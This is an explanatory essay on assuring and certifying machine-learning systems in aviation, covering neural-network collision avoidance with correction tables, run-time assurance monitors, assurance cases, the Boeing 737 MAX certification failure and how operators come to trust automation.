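The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. It is a plan and does not give applicants an accepted way to show compliance. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* says both agencies are still developing guidance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, also found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

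The cargo company could not rely on the new standard alone for a detector whose mistakes could cause a crash. It would have to agree on project-specific terms with the authority and design the aeroplane so that other parts prevent most of the detector's errors from becoming dangerous.

### Collision avoidance, where the right answers are known

Aircraft collision avoidance offers much stronger evidence than the W-shaped process can usually provide. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its intended successor, ACAS X, has a version for uncrewed aircraft called ACAS Xu, which also issues instructions to turn left or right. Engineers model how two aircraft might move, and a computer scores every possible instruction in every situation. In flight, the system looks up the situation and issues the instruction with the highest score.

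The tables of scores are too large for current flight management computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, reports that the raw output takes hundreds of gigabytes. After engineers thinned it out by a factor of about 180, the horizontal table for ACAS Xu still exceeded 2 gigabytes. The system would need at least 4, and a current flight management computer offers about half a gigabyte. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in much less space, but an error in the copy could steer an aircraft towards the one it is trying to avoid.

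One way to check such a network is to prove that it has certain properties. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One such property might be that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. Reluplex searches for an input that meets those conditions but violates the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input that meets the conditions. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many such inputs.

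The proof is possible because each neuron in these networks either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once the program fixes which neurons do which, the network reduces to linear equations. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, and although the program can rule out many at once, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Even a network that satisfies all ten properties could turn the aircraft the wrong way in a situation that none of them covers.

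Christensen and colleagues use a "safety net", which guarantees agreement with the whole table:

1. Engineers run the trained network on every entry in the original table.
2. Wherever the network gives the wrong instruction, they store the right one in a smaller table of corrections.
3. In flight, the system checks the corrections first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

They built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS X, one horizontal and one vertical. The counts of grid points and corrections below follow from their figures.

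| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the table (grid points) | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65 per cent | 97.77 per cent |
| Corrections stored | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Networks and corrections together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(1 MiB is slightly more than a million bytes.) Both fit in current avionics. On a workstation, both respond in well under a thousandth of a second, and the system needs a new instruction only once a second. Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes with the 4 gigabytes that ACAS X needs, which is about 860 times and 18 times as much.

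That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the simplified systems cover far fewer situations than ACAS X. The horizontal one, for instance, fixes both aircraft at a single speed. A plain list with one byte for the correct instruction at each grid point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, in each case less than the safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. They also warn against treating their sizes as estimates for a real product. A full ACAS Xu would have around 1.2 billion situations, compared with 53,792 for one of their horizontal networks. Compression is necessary at that scale, but nobody has yet shown how many corrections it would take.

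The argument for certification is stronger than the argument about size. Since the engineers check every entry, they don't have to estimate how the network will generalise across the table. They train and test on the same data, which the W-shaped process normally forbids, because they want the network to memorise a known list. A poor network is also as safe as a good one, though it needs a longer list of corrections.

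The guarantee covers only the grid points. Aircraft also fly between them, and the system rounds each situation to the nearest one. The horizontal table has 41 bearings, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced, so rounding could shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a range of 10,000 feet, that is nearly 800 feet to one side. The original tables handled this by interpolating between entries. For an earlier safety net, from 2021, Damour and colleagues divided the space into 304,000 boxes, used proof tools to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box, and stored corrections for the boxes where agreement wasn't confirmed. This covers the space between grid points, but only for one pair of speeds and one moment in the encounter.

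The table is also the specification, so if its designers misjudged how quickly pilots respond or how intruders manoeuvre, the safety net will reproduce their mistake. The German researchers assume that every intruder broadcasts its position, so their proof does not cover encounters with a glider that doesn't. Validating the table itself requires simulated encounters, flight tests and expert review.

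### Why the method does not carry over to cameras

A collision-avoidance network receives a few numbers, such as range and bearing, while a camera produces thousands or millions. Even at 100 by 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible images, so no engineer could run a network on all of them.

No table lists the right answer for every possible image, so a faster computer would not solve the problem. To write one, someone would have to define in pixels what counts as a runway in rain, at dusk or with a tractor parked beside it. EASA considers it impossible to codify every background that an image might contain. Engineers can label the photographs they have, but those are only a sample of the possible images.

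Rounding to the nearest known case also fails for images, because two photographs can be almost identical pixel by pixel when only one of them contains a distant person on the runway. A list of corrected images would therefore help only if the camera produced exactly the same image again. Rounding suits range and bearing better, because two situations with almost the same values usually call for the same instruction.

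Engineers might still use proof tools to show that slightly darkening a particular photograph will not change the network's answer. In 2024 EASA judged such methods promising but limited to local checks like this one. The company could also split the landing system in two, so that the camera network only estimates the aeroplane's position and a table or conventional program determines the response. The second part could then have strong guarantees, but they would all depend on the position estimate being right.

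### Run-time assurance

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned component is always right can try to limit the effects of its errors. One method is run-time assurance, which Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, consider the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. They cite F3269-21, a standard practice for uncrewed aircraft from the standards body ASTM, and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance.

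In this arrangement, a complex controller, perhaps a neural network, normally flies the aircraft while a simple monitor watches the aircraft's state and the controller's commands. When a defined switching condition is met, the monitor hands control to a verified fallback that keeps the aircraft safe. This lets engineers apply their most rigorous methods to the monitor, the switching condition and the fallback, and accept weaker evidence about the controller.

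Suppose a drone must stay at least 10 metres from a wall, and its fallback is to brake to a hover. It is flying towards the wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Braking may take up to 0.3 seconds to start, and the distance sensor may be wrong by a metre.

A designer who assumed a steady speed during the delay would switch at 24 metres. But the reason for having a monitor is that the controller might do something foolish, such as accelerating at the last moment. If it can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, the drone covers 3.23 metres during the delay and reaches 11.5 metres per second, from which it needs another 13.23 metres to stop. The safe switching distance is therefore:

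10 (limit) + 3.23 (delay) + 13.23 (braking) + 1 (sensor error) ≈ 27.5 metres.

The controller enters this calculation only through the maximum acceleration the motors allow. The company could therefore retrain the controller every week without affecting the proof, provided the motors, brakes and sensors stayed the same.

Engineers would have to prove several things about the rest of the system. The bounds in the calculation must hold throughout the domain. For example, if a tailwind cut the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone could stop little more than a metre from the wall. The monitor must run on time even if the controller's software crashes or uses up the processor. The switch must work, and the controller must be unable to override it. The fallback must stay safe after the first few seconds, since a hovering drone eventually runs out of battery. Someone must also justify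 the 10-metre limit, because a monitor can work correctly and still enforce the wrong limit.

### Where monitors run into trouble

Monitors sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong. The drone's monitor has to allow for the worst braking delay, sensor error and last-moment acceleration all at once, although they will rarely coincide. By the same formula, a drone 12 metres from the wall may approach at no more than about 0.8 metres per second. A skilful controller that would approach at 2 metres per second and stop at 11 metres would be interrupted every time, even though it would have stayed within the distance limit. Hobbs and Li warn that frequent needless interventions can lead people to turn a system off. The designers of Auto-GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, had it wait until after a human pilot would have acted. Better brakes and sensors also reduce needless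 interventions, because the monitor can then allow for smaller delays and errors.

Some phases of flight have no safe fallback. An aeroplane can't hover, as a drone usually can. The cargo aeroplane can climb away during most of an approach, but after touchdown it may have too little runway left to take off again, and if it is short of fuel it may not reach another airfield. The monitor therefore has to act while the aeroplane can still climb away or divert. Before each approach, for instance, it could check that the aeroplane has enough fuel to divert and that the other airfield has a landing aid that doesn't depend on the camera. These checks reduce the danger but don't remove it, because a fault can still appear when it is too late to do either.

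A monitor that shares a sensor with the component it checks can miss every error that the sensor causes. Suppose the runway detector makes a dangerous error on 1 approach in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those errors. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the error, a dangerous error goes undetected on one approach in a million. But if a tenth of the detector's errors come from low sun on the lens, and the monitor uses the same camera and misses all of those, a dangerous error goes undetected on about one approach in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. The company could give the monitor satellite navigation or radar instead, but it should still look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply or an incorrect runway position in a database that both systems use.

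Run-time assurance also needs a limit that a simple program can check. Such a program can easily check the distance from a wall or the disagreement between two position estimates, but checking whether somebody is standing on the runway is much harder. If the only practical monitor is another neural network using another camera, that monitor is also a learned component, and its makers have to collect data, train it and verify it through the same W-shaped process as the detector it monitors.

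## How evidence becomes an authority's justified confidence

Even if the cargo company brought the authority results from thousands of test approaches, a proof about its monitor and a full account of how it chose its training images, the authority would still have to decide whether this evidence was enough. Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in a specified context. The level of assurance depends on who has to be confident, how much confidence the risks and benefits require, and how much the evidence justifies.

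The argument and evidence needed depend on the decision and the audience. A safety release for flights over a test range needs different ones from a certificate for daily service. The company's directors want to know whether the aeroplane will make money and what liability it brings, while the authority wants to know whether it meets the rules. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 MAX to service after its grounding, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Tate notes that this might influence the public but was irrelevant to regulators.

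### Trustworthy but impossible to certify

In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, NASA's Holloway (2019) imagines a world like ours but with an oracle, Quinn, who is never wrong. If Quinn declares that some automatic landing software is suitable for an aircraft, the authority can approve it without asking who built it or how. In our world the same software might be just as suitable, but the authority has to find that out. Holloway thinks current practice cannot establish suitability with certainty, except perhaps in impractically simple cases.

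Tate compares autonomous systems to early bridges, which were often easier to build than to rate for weight. A short test can't distinguish a landing system that meets the one-in-a-billion limit from one that fails ten times as often as the limit allows, so an authority that approved the first on such a test would have to approve the second too. If it refuses both, the island clinic has to wait for its medicines even though a good aeroplane could deliver them.

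The company can either look for other kinds of evidence or ask to do something less dangerous, for which the evidence it already has may be enough.

### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case sets out the argument from the evidence to the decision. The standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a way of diagramming such arguments, defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system will operate as intended for a defined application and environment. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes this definition and reports that carmakers and medical device makers already use assurance cases.

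The top claim is what the applicant wants the authority to believe. Evidence rarely directly supports a claim as broad as "the aeroplane is safe enough", so the applicant breaks it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test, proof or inspection to support. A claim the applicant asserts without support is an assumption.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template cases for Britain's defence laboratory, describe two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a video of the aeroplane landing on a road. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that nobody checked the test results.

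Here is a short case for the cargo aeroplane, with invented numbers. The top claim is that the aeroplane lands dangerously on at most one approach in a million on dry runways within its stated domain.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The runway detector makes a dangerous error on at most 1 approach in 1,000 | 3,000 approaches without one | Most of the approaches took place around midday |
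| 2. The monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000 of those errors | 3,000 simulated errors, all caught | Real errors may be harder to catch |
| 3. Whatever causes the detector's error does not make the monitor more likely to miss it | A search for shared sensors, power supplies and data | Both use the same database of runway positions |
| 4. After a warning, the aeroplane abandons the approach safely | Flight tests, and a fuel check before each approach | A warning may come after touchdown |
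| 5. Nothing else makes its landings dangerous | A hazard analysis | A tractor may be on the runway |

Multiplying the first two figures gives one in a million, but that result is valid only if the third claim is true. The fourth claim is needed because catching an error is no use if the aeroplane crashes while climbing away. The fifth claim makes the list complete.

The doubt about relying on midday flights is realistic. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed camera-based automatic landing to find the conditions in which an aircraft can land safely, and their method identified a low sun as a condition that could make landing unsafe. The company could fly several hundred approaches at dawn and dusk, or exclude low-sun conditions from the operating domain and make fewer deliveries in winter.

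It could also look inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes that a landing network should at least separate content (roughly, what is in the scene) from style (how the scene looks). The study trained a network to locate points on runways and broke its internal signals into parts that people can interpret. If the predictions depend mostly on the parts that represent content, the network is less likely to be relying on something like a dark strip on pale ground. That would strengthen the first claim in a way that more desert landings could not, although it would not provide an error rate.

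Extra checks help with the second claim if they fail for different reasons. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a landing system that compares the network's output with position estimates from satellite and inertial navigation and from a radio landing aid. The system also uses the network's confidence score and checks whether the runway's corners form a plausible shape. A low sun could make both the confidence score and the shape check unreliable, but it would not affect the radio signal.

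The tractor defeats the fifth claim outright. The company could add a sub-claim about detecting obstacles, or narrow the top claim so that it covers only landings that miss the runway. Narrowing the claim would repair the argument without making the aeroplane safer, so another part of its case would have to cover tractors.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, explain how to combine confidence in the parts. If the sub-claims together guarantee the top claim and are independent of one another, confidence in the top claim is the product of confidence in each. With 95 per cent confidence in all five:

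0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

If the claims may not be independent, the assessor can add up the doubts, as after a software update. This leaves at least 75 per cent confidence. To reach 95 per cent for the whole case, the company would need to reduce each doubt to about 1 per cent. For the first claim, that means about 4,600 clean approaches instead of 3,000. A case with twenty independent claims, each at 95 per cent, would justify only about 36 per cent confidence in its conclusion. These calculations treat statistical confidence as a degree of belief, which is a simplification.

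### Ways of building the argument

Goal Structuring Notation calls claims "goals", argument steps "strategies" and items of evidence "solutions". It arranges them in a diagram that a reviewer can follow from the top claim down to a particular test report. The diagram makes missing evidence easy to spot, but an invalid argument can look as tidy as a valid one.

The Overarching Properties offer more help with what to argue. They came out of workshops that the FAA began in 2015 to reduce its many assurance objectives to a few. According to Holloway, an authority can appropriately approve a product for use on an aircraft if it has these three properties:

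- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what the people affected want, safety needs and regulations included.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description requires, in foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The group that developed the properties first tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has them. Case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach, so the group turned to explicit arguments. Holloway's account is not official guidance, and it treats the sufficiency of the three properties as an assumption that nobody has conclusively demonstrated.

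In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway list projects that have used the properties, in answer to critics who find them too abstract. One project assessed a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. The assessors established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that the data were representative. This result is useful because it shows the developers what they still need. For a runway guidance system, the argument covered the quality of the training data, performance measures and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

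However, the properties rely on a separate safety assessment. An effect counts as unacceptable if it compromises that assessment, so if the assessors have underestimated a danger, a product could appear to have all three properties and still be unsafe.

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 concentrates on the quality of the reasoning. They want sub-claims to guarantee the claim above them wherever possible, because a step that merely makes the claim likely can hide doubts. Where a guarantee is impossible, the applicant should mark the gap. They also ask whether evidence can tell a true claim from a false one. A popular measure of this is:

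weight = (A − B) ÷ (A + B),

where A is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and B is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

The cargo aeroplane has made 300 safe desert landings. If its detector makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 approaches, the chance of 300 approaches without one is about 0.74. If it errs once in 100 approaches, the chance is about 0.05. As evidence for the lower error rate over the higher one, the landings have a weight of (0.74 − 0.05) ÷ (0.74 + 0.05), or about 0.87 out of 1. They have zero weight as evidence that the aeroplane can land in snow, because how it handles snow doesn't affect its chance of landing safely in the desert.

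In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby advise against calculating such numbers and prefer informal judgements such as "low" or "high", but they still want the applicant to ask the question. In one of their examples, an analyst claims that a system "passed N tests", then realises that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. The analyst changes the claim to N successes in a row with no other failures.

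### Confirmation bias

Assurance cases are prone to confirmation bias because the people who write them usually want the system approved. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some critics consider this an endemic vulnerability.

The best-known example in aviation is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, with 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, and that a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined its preparation.

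Bloomfield and Rushby argue that an applicant should search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety case, as systematically as safety engineers search for hazards, and record each one with its answer. They regard diligent outside reviewers as a good defence, but reviewers tend to be involved only periodically and late. A separate team could therefore write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. Its task is easier than the applicant's, because one strong defeater is enough to undermine the safety case.

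A shared list of past mistakes would help such a team. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies the doubts found in publicly available cases but leaves user studies for future work.

Another idea is to score a case by how many defeaters its writers have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 3|4 means three resolved out of four, and reports that some researchers see limits to it. The score is easy to abuse, because a team could raise it from 3|4 to 19|20 by adding and resolving 16 trivial defeaters while the one serious defeater remained unresolved.

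There is also no agreed point at which to stop searching. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, concludes that practitioners must set their own thresholds. Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers in 2020, but countercases had yet to be evaluated. The replies are sensible, but they don't prove that the method finds dangers that would otherwise be missed. An authority would be safer choosing who writes the countercase, since an applicant's staff may find it easier to think of doubts they can answer.

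### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the aeroplane met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a software function, MCAS, that countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

MCAS relied on one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on the fuselage. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aeroplane crashed. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false reading. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board.

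The pilots were supposed to be the defence against such a fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes Boeing's reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and immediately counter it, without exceptional skill or strength. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. Boeing therefore rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic".

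Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. In the real flights, the sensor's false reading also set off the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that they "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

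An assurance case would have included the claim that crews will promptly counter unintended activation, with the simulator tests as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's question shows why that evidence is weak. A crew that would be confused by several simultaneous alarms could still have done well in the simulator, which did not reproduce those alarms, so the tests could not distinguish an adequate crew response from an inadequate one.

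The assumption did sometimes hold. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aeroplane had the same fault and landed safely. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the committee's Democratic staff, explains that a third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew how to stop it. But a crew response that usually works is not enough. If MCAS activated wrongly once in 100,000 flight hours, about the most that a "major" rating allows, and one crew in ten failed to recover, the aeroplane would crash from this cause once in a million flight hours, a thousand times the rate allowed for a catastrophic condition.

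The rating therefore determined how much evidence Boeing had to produce. If the function had been rated catastrophic, its dependence on one sensor at a time would have been hard to justify under the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

The FAA had incomplete information about MCAS, an automated flight control function, when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to reflect this change. None of the documents Boeing submitted evaluated MCAS as one complete function. Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the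 draft crew manual, so the FAA board that assessed crew training was not fully aware of it. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) concluded that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Delegation made this harder to correct. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to find, on the agency's behalf, that parts of a design comply with the rules. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, because manufacturers employ many of the experts. The joint team objected to how little the FAA was able to check, not to delegation itself or even to the large share of findings delegated to Boeing. The FAA's oversight office had too few specialists, some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects, and the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's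 proposed work on it was adequate. The team also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA. The inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that these staff were independent enough.

In Tate's terms, the FAA was the right body to be confident in the aeroplane, and it was confident. But the "major" rating set the required confidence too low, and the evidence did not justify even that level, so the aeroplane was certified without being assured.

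Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The House committee's staff concluded more broadly that the crashes of a "compliant airplane" were clear evidence of a fundamentally flawed regulatory system. The joint team found it difficult to tell from the fragmented documents whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance, but agreed that complying with every rule does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe, since the rules cannot cover every interaction. It also criticised the rule for modified designs, which let Boeing and the FAA concentrate on what had changed since earlier 737s without analysing every interaction across the whole aeroplane.

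A written assurance case might have exposed the missing alarms, because it would have put the assumption about pilots next to its evidence. It might equally have repeated the assumption, as the Nimrod's case repeated its own. Somebody at the FAA would have needed the time, knowledge and independence to challenge the assumption about pilots.

### What approvals of automated aircraft have rested on

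The maker of a pilotless aircraft doesn't have to assume how quickly a pilot will react, but must show that something else will deal with the failures a pilot would have handled. Authorities have so far accepted highly automated aircraft by restricting how the aircraft are used, writing rules for a particular design, or requiring a human backup.

Garmin Autoland lands a light aircraft when its pilot cannot. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport considering weather, fuel and runway length, reports its actions to air traffic control, lands and stops the engine. The FAA first approved it in 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. It finds the runway using satellite navigation and stored data, so certifying it does not require showing what a neural network has learned from camera images.

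The approval covers only emergencies. If the pilot has collapsed and nobody else on board can fly, a system that succeeds 99 times in 100 turns a probable crash into a probable landing, even though that success rate would be far too low for routine flights. It may be harder to show that the system will not interfere when the pilot is well, because such a fault could affect any flight.

Autoland first completed a landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, near Denver. It engaged automatically after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure, and landed the aircraft safely. According to the operator, the two pilots were not incapacitated but chose to leave the system on because of the weather, the mountains and the unexplained fault. The landing was good evidence of capability in difficult conditions, but one success provides very little information about a failure rate.

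In October 2023, China's civil aviation authority issued a type certificate for the EHang EH216-S, a small electric aircraft that carries two passengers and no pilot. The authority had first written special conditions for the design, because existing rules did not fit it. The aircraft flies preset routes while staff on the ground monitor it. In March 2025 the authority gave operating certificates to two companies, which allowed them to begin paid passenger flights at approved sites.

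EHang has reported more than 40,000 test flights. Even if none of them involved a dangerous failure, that record would establish only that the failure rate is below about one in 13,000 flights, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit alone is far too weak to justify carrying passengers, so the approval must have depended heavily on design analysis, ground tests and route restrictions. An outsider can't easily judge how strong that other evidence was without seeing the argument that connects it to the decision.

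Aviation International News' *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reported on 1 December that no electric air taxi had received an FAA type certificate. The FAA has instead let companies fly real missions before certification, under a pilot programme that began with an executive order in June 2025. In March 2026 the government chose eight projects, and the FAA plans to use what it learns from them to write rules.

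Three of the companies in the programme are testing autonomous flight, and their arrangements differ:

| Company | Aircraft | Flights in 2026 | People in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elroy Air | Chaparral, a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft | Logistics demonstrations in Louisiana | Nobody on board |
| Joby | Converted Cessna Caravan | A tour from coast to coast | An operator on the ground and a safety pilot on board |
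| Reliable Robotics | Converted Cessna Caravan | Flights at Albuquerque's airport | A remote pilot in California and a safety pilot on board |

The Chaparral's flights in late August were the programme's first uncrewed flights. Joby said that its safety pilot made no control inputs during the eastbound crossing. That is impressive, but 30 hours without an intervention would still be consistent with needing one every 10 hours. The safety pilot also does some tasks that the aircraft would have to do itself to be certified for uncrewed flight. These flights can supply evidence for that certification but cannot replace it.

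The FAA can also waive a rule for a particular small-drone operation if the applicant makes a good enough safety case. Mondaq (2026), a site that carries law firms' articles, describes a new version of this power, which Congress created in section 927 of a 2024 law and the FAA explained in a notice on 1 April 2026. It lets the FAA waive any of its regulations for a drone, including those that its ordinary waiver rule doesn't cover. Unlike an applicant for an exemption, the applicant doesn't have to show that the flights would benefit the public, but must show that they would not adversely affect safety or would be as safe as flights under the rule.

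An operation can qualify for the waiver process if it has minimal public impact, if it is rare and valuable (such as a search for a missing person), if it is new, or if the process itself would lead to a safer result. One of these appears to be enough. The applicant then supports its safety case with documents such as operating and emergency procedures, a training programme, flight history and a risk analysis. The FAA also does its own risk analysis, so it doesn't have to depend on the applicant's.

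The safety case concerns an operation, so the applicant can use where and how the aircraft flies as evidence. Suppose a drone crashes once in 1,000 hours, and over farmland one crash in 10,000 hits somebody. It would then hit a person about once in 10 million hours. About 3,000 hours of flying without a crash would support the crash rate with 95 per cent confidence, and a map of where people live and work could support the chance of a crash hitting somebody. Over a town, where perhaps one crash in 100 would hit somebody, the same drone would hit a person once in 100,000 hours.

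Restricting the flights lets the applicant replace an untestable claim with two testable ones. The second can become false without any change to the drone, for example if a festival fills the fields with people, so the operator has to keep checking it.

In August 2025 the FAA also proposed general rules, called Part 108, so that routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight would no longer need individual permission. The rules, which were still a proposal in April 2026, would replace the type certificate with a manufacturer's declaration that the drone meets standards the FAA has accepted. The FAA would not have to examine every design in detail, but manufacturers would do much of the checking, so the agency would need enough specialists of its own to test what they declare.

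## How trust forms, how it is measured and how it goes wrong

A certificate allows the cargo company to fly its aeroplane, but the supervisors watching each landing still decide whether to take the controls. Psychologists study such decisions by asking what a person's trust in a machine is based on and how strong it must be before the person lets the machine continue.

### What trust rests on

In Lee and See's model, trust in a machine rests on its performance, the process by which it works and its designers' purpose. A supervisor who has watched an aeroplane make 300 safe desert landings knows about its performance. One who has also learned that its network was trained on few pictures of snow knows something about process, and can predict that the good record may not last once it has to land on snow. A supervisor whose trust rests on performance alone cannot foresee this, and can lose that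 trust after one bad landing because they cannot tell whether the fault will recur.

Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 studies in 2015 and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as how risky the task is, how busy the person is and how confident they feel of doing it themselves. Learned trust comes from what the person has heard about the system and from using it. A company can build learned trust through training and can change parts of the situation, for instance by giving each supervisor fewer aeroplanes to watch. It can do little about dispositional trust except through its choice of supervisors.

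These two models explain why trust is high or low, but not when someone will take over. In experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in the 1990s, Lee and Moray found that operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. A newer threshold model, called IMPACTS homeostasis, compares a person's trust with the trust that the task seems to require. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, apply it to flight crews. Both quantities change from moment to moment, and the person intervenes when:

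required trust > actual trust.

Suppose a supervisor's trust in the cargo aeroplane is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taxiing requires trust of 0.3, and landing in a gusty wind requires 0.8. The supervisor will let the aeroplane taxi by itself but will take over for the landing, even though their trust in it hasn't changed.

### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is for each task. Researchers often draw this as a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, over-trust above it and under-trust below it.

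Misuse and disuse are the corresponding mistakes in behaviour. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues define misuse as relying on automation too much, or using it in conditions or for purposes its designers did not intend. Disuse is relying on it too little or rejecting it, which wastes its benefits.

A person's trust in a machine can match its average reliability but still be too high or too low nearly every time they use it. Since the runway detector makes dangerous errors far more often in snow than in dry conditions, a supervisor with a single overall impression would trust it slightly too little on dry days and far too much on snowy ones. Lee and See use the word "resolution" for how finely a person's trust varies with such differences. People can also fail to distinguish between machines. PsyPost's *Study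 on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable drone lowers an operator's trust in the whole swarm.

Over-reliance may also weaken the skills a pilot needs when the automation fails. In November 2026, a US general aviation safety committee warned that depending too much on autopilots, together with declining hand-flying skills, can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*).

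### Measuring trust

The most common way to measure trust is to ask people about it. In a widely used questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate twelve statements, such as "I can trust the system", from one to seven. The questionnaire is cheap to use and addresses the attitude directly. However, it usually yields one score for a whole session, and that score depends on when researchers ask. In trials with self-driving vehicles, eight four-minute trips produced higher reported trust than four eight-minute trips, although the total time was the same.

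Researchers can measure trust by watching what people do instead of asking them. They record how often someone takes over, how long they wait and how often they check the machine's work. Physiological measures such as eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance produce a continuous record without interrupting the task, which a questionnaire can't do.

The three methods often disagree because they measure different things. A supervisor might rate their trust in the cargo aeroplane at six out of seven but take control for a third of its landings because the company's insurer requires practice. Their heart might also race during every landing, including the ones they fly themselves. All three readings would be accurate, but only the rating would reflect trust.

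Behaviour is an ambiguous sign of trust even when no insurer is involved. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* reports that two pilots let Garmin Autoland finish its landing near Denver, but the operator said they were ready to take back control if the system malfunctioned, so their behaviour doesn't show that they trusted it completely. Similarly, a supervisor can respond to every alarm a monitor gives and still check the runway when it is silent, because responding takes confidence that the alarms are real, while relying on silence takes confidence that the monitor will detect any danger. False alarms mainly damage the first kind of confidence, and missed dangers the second.

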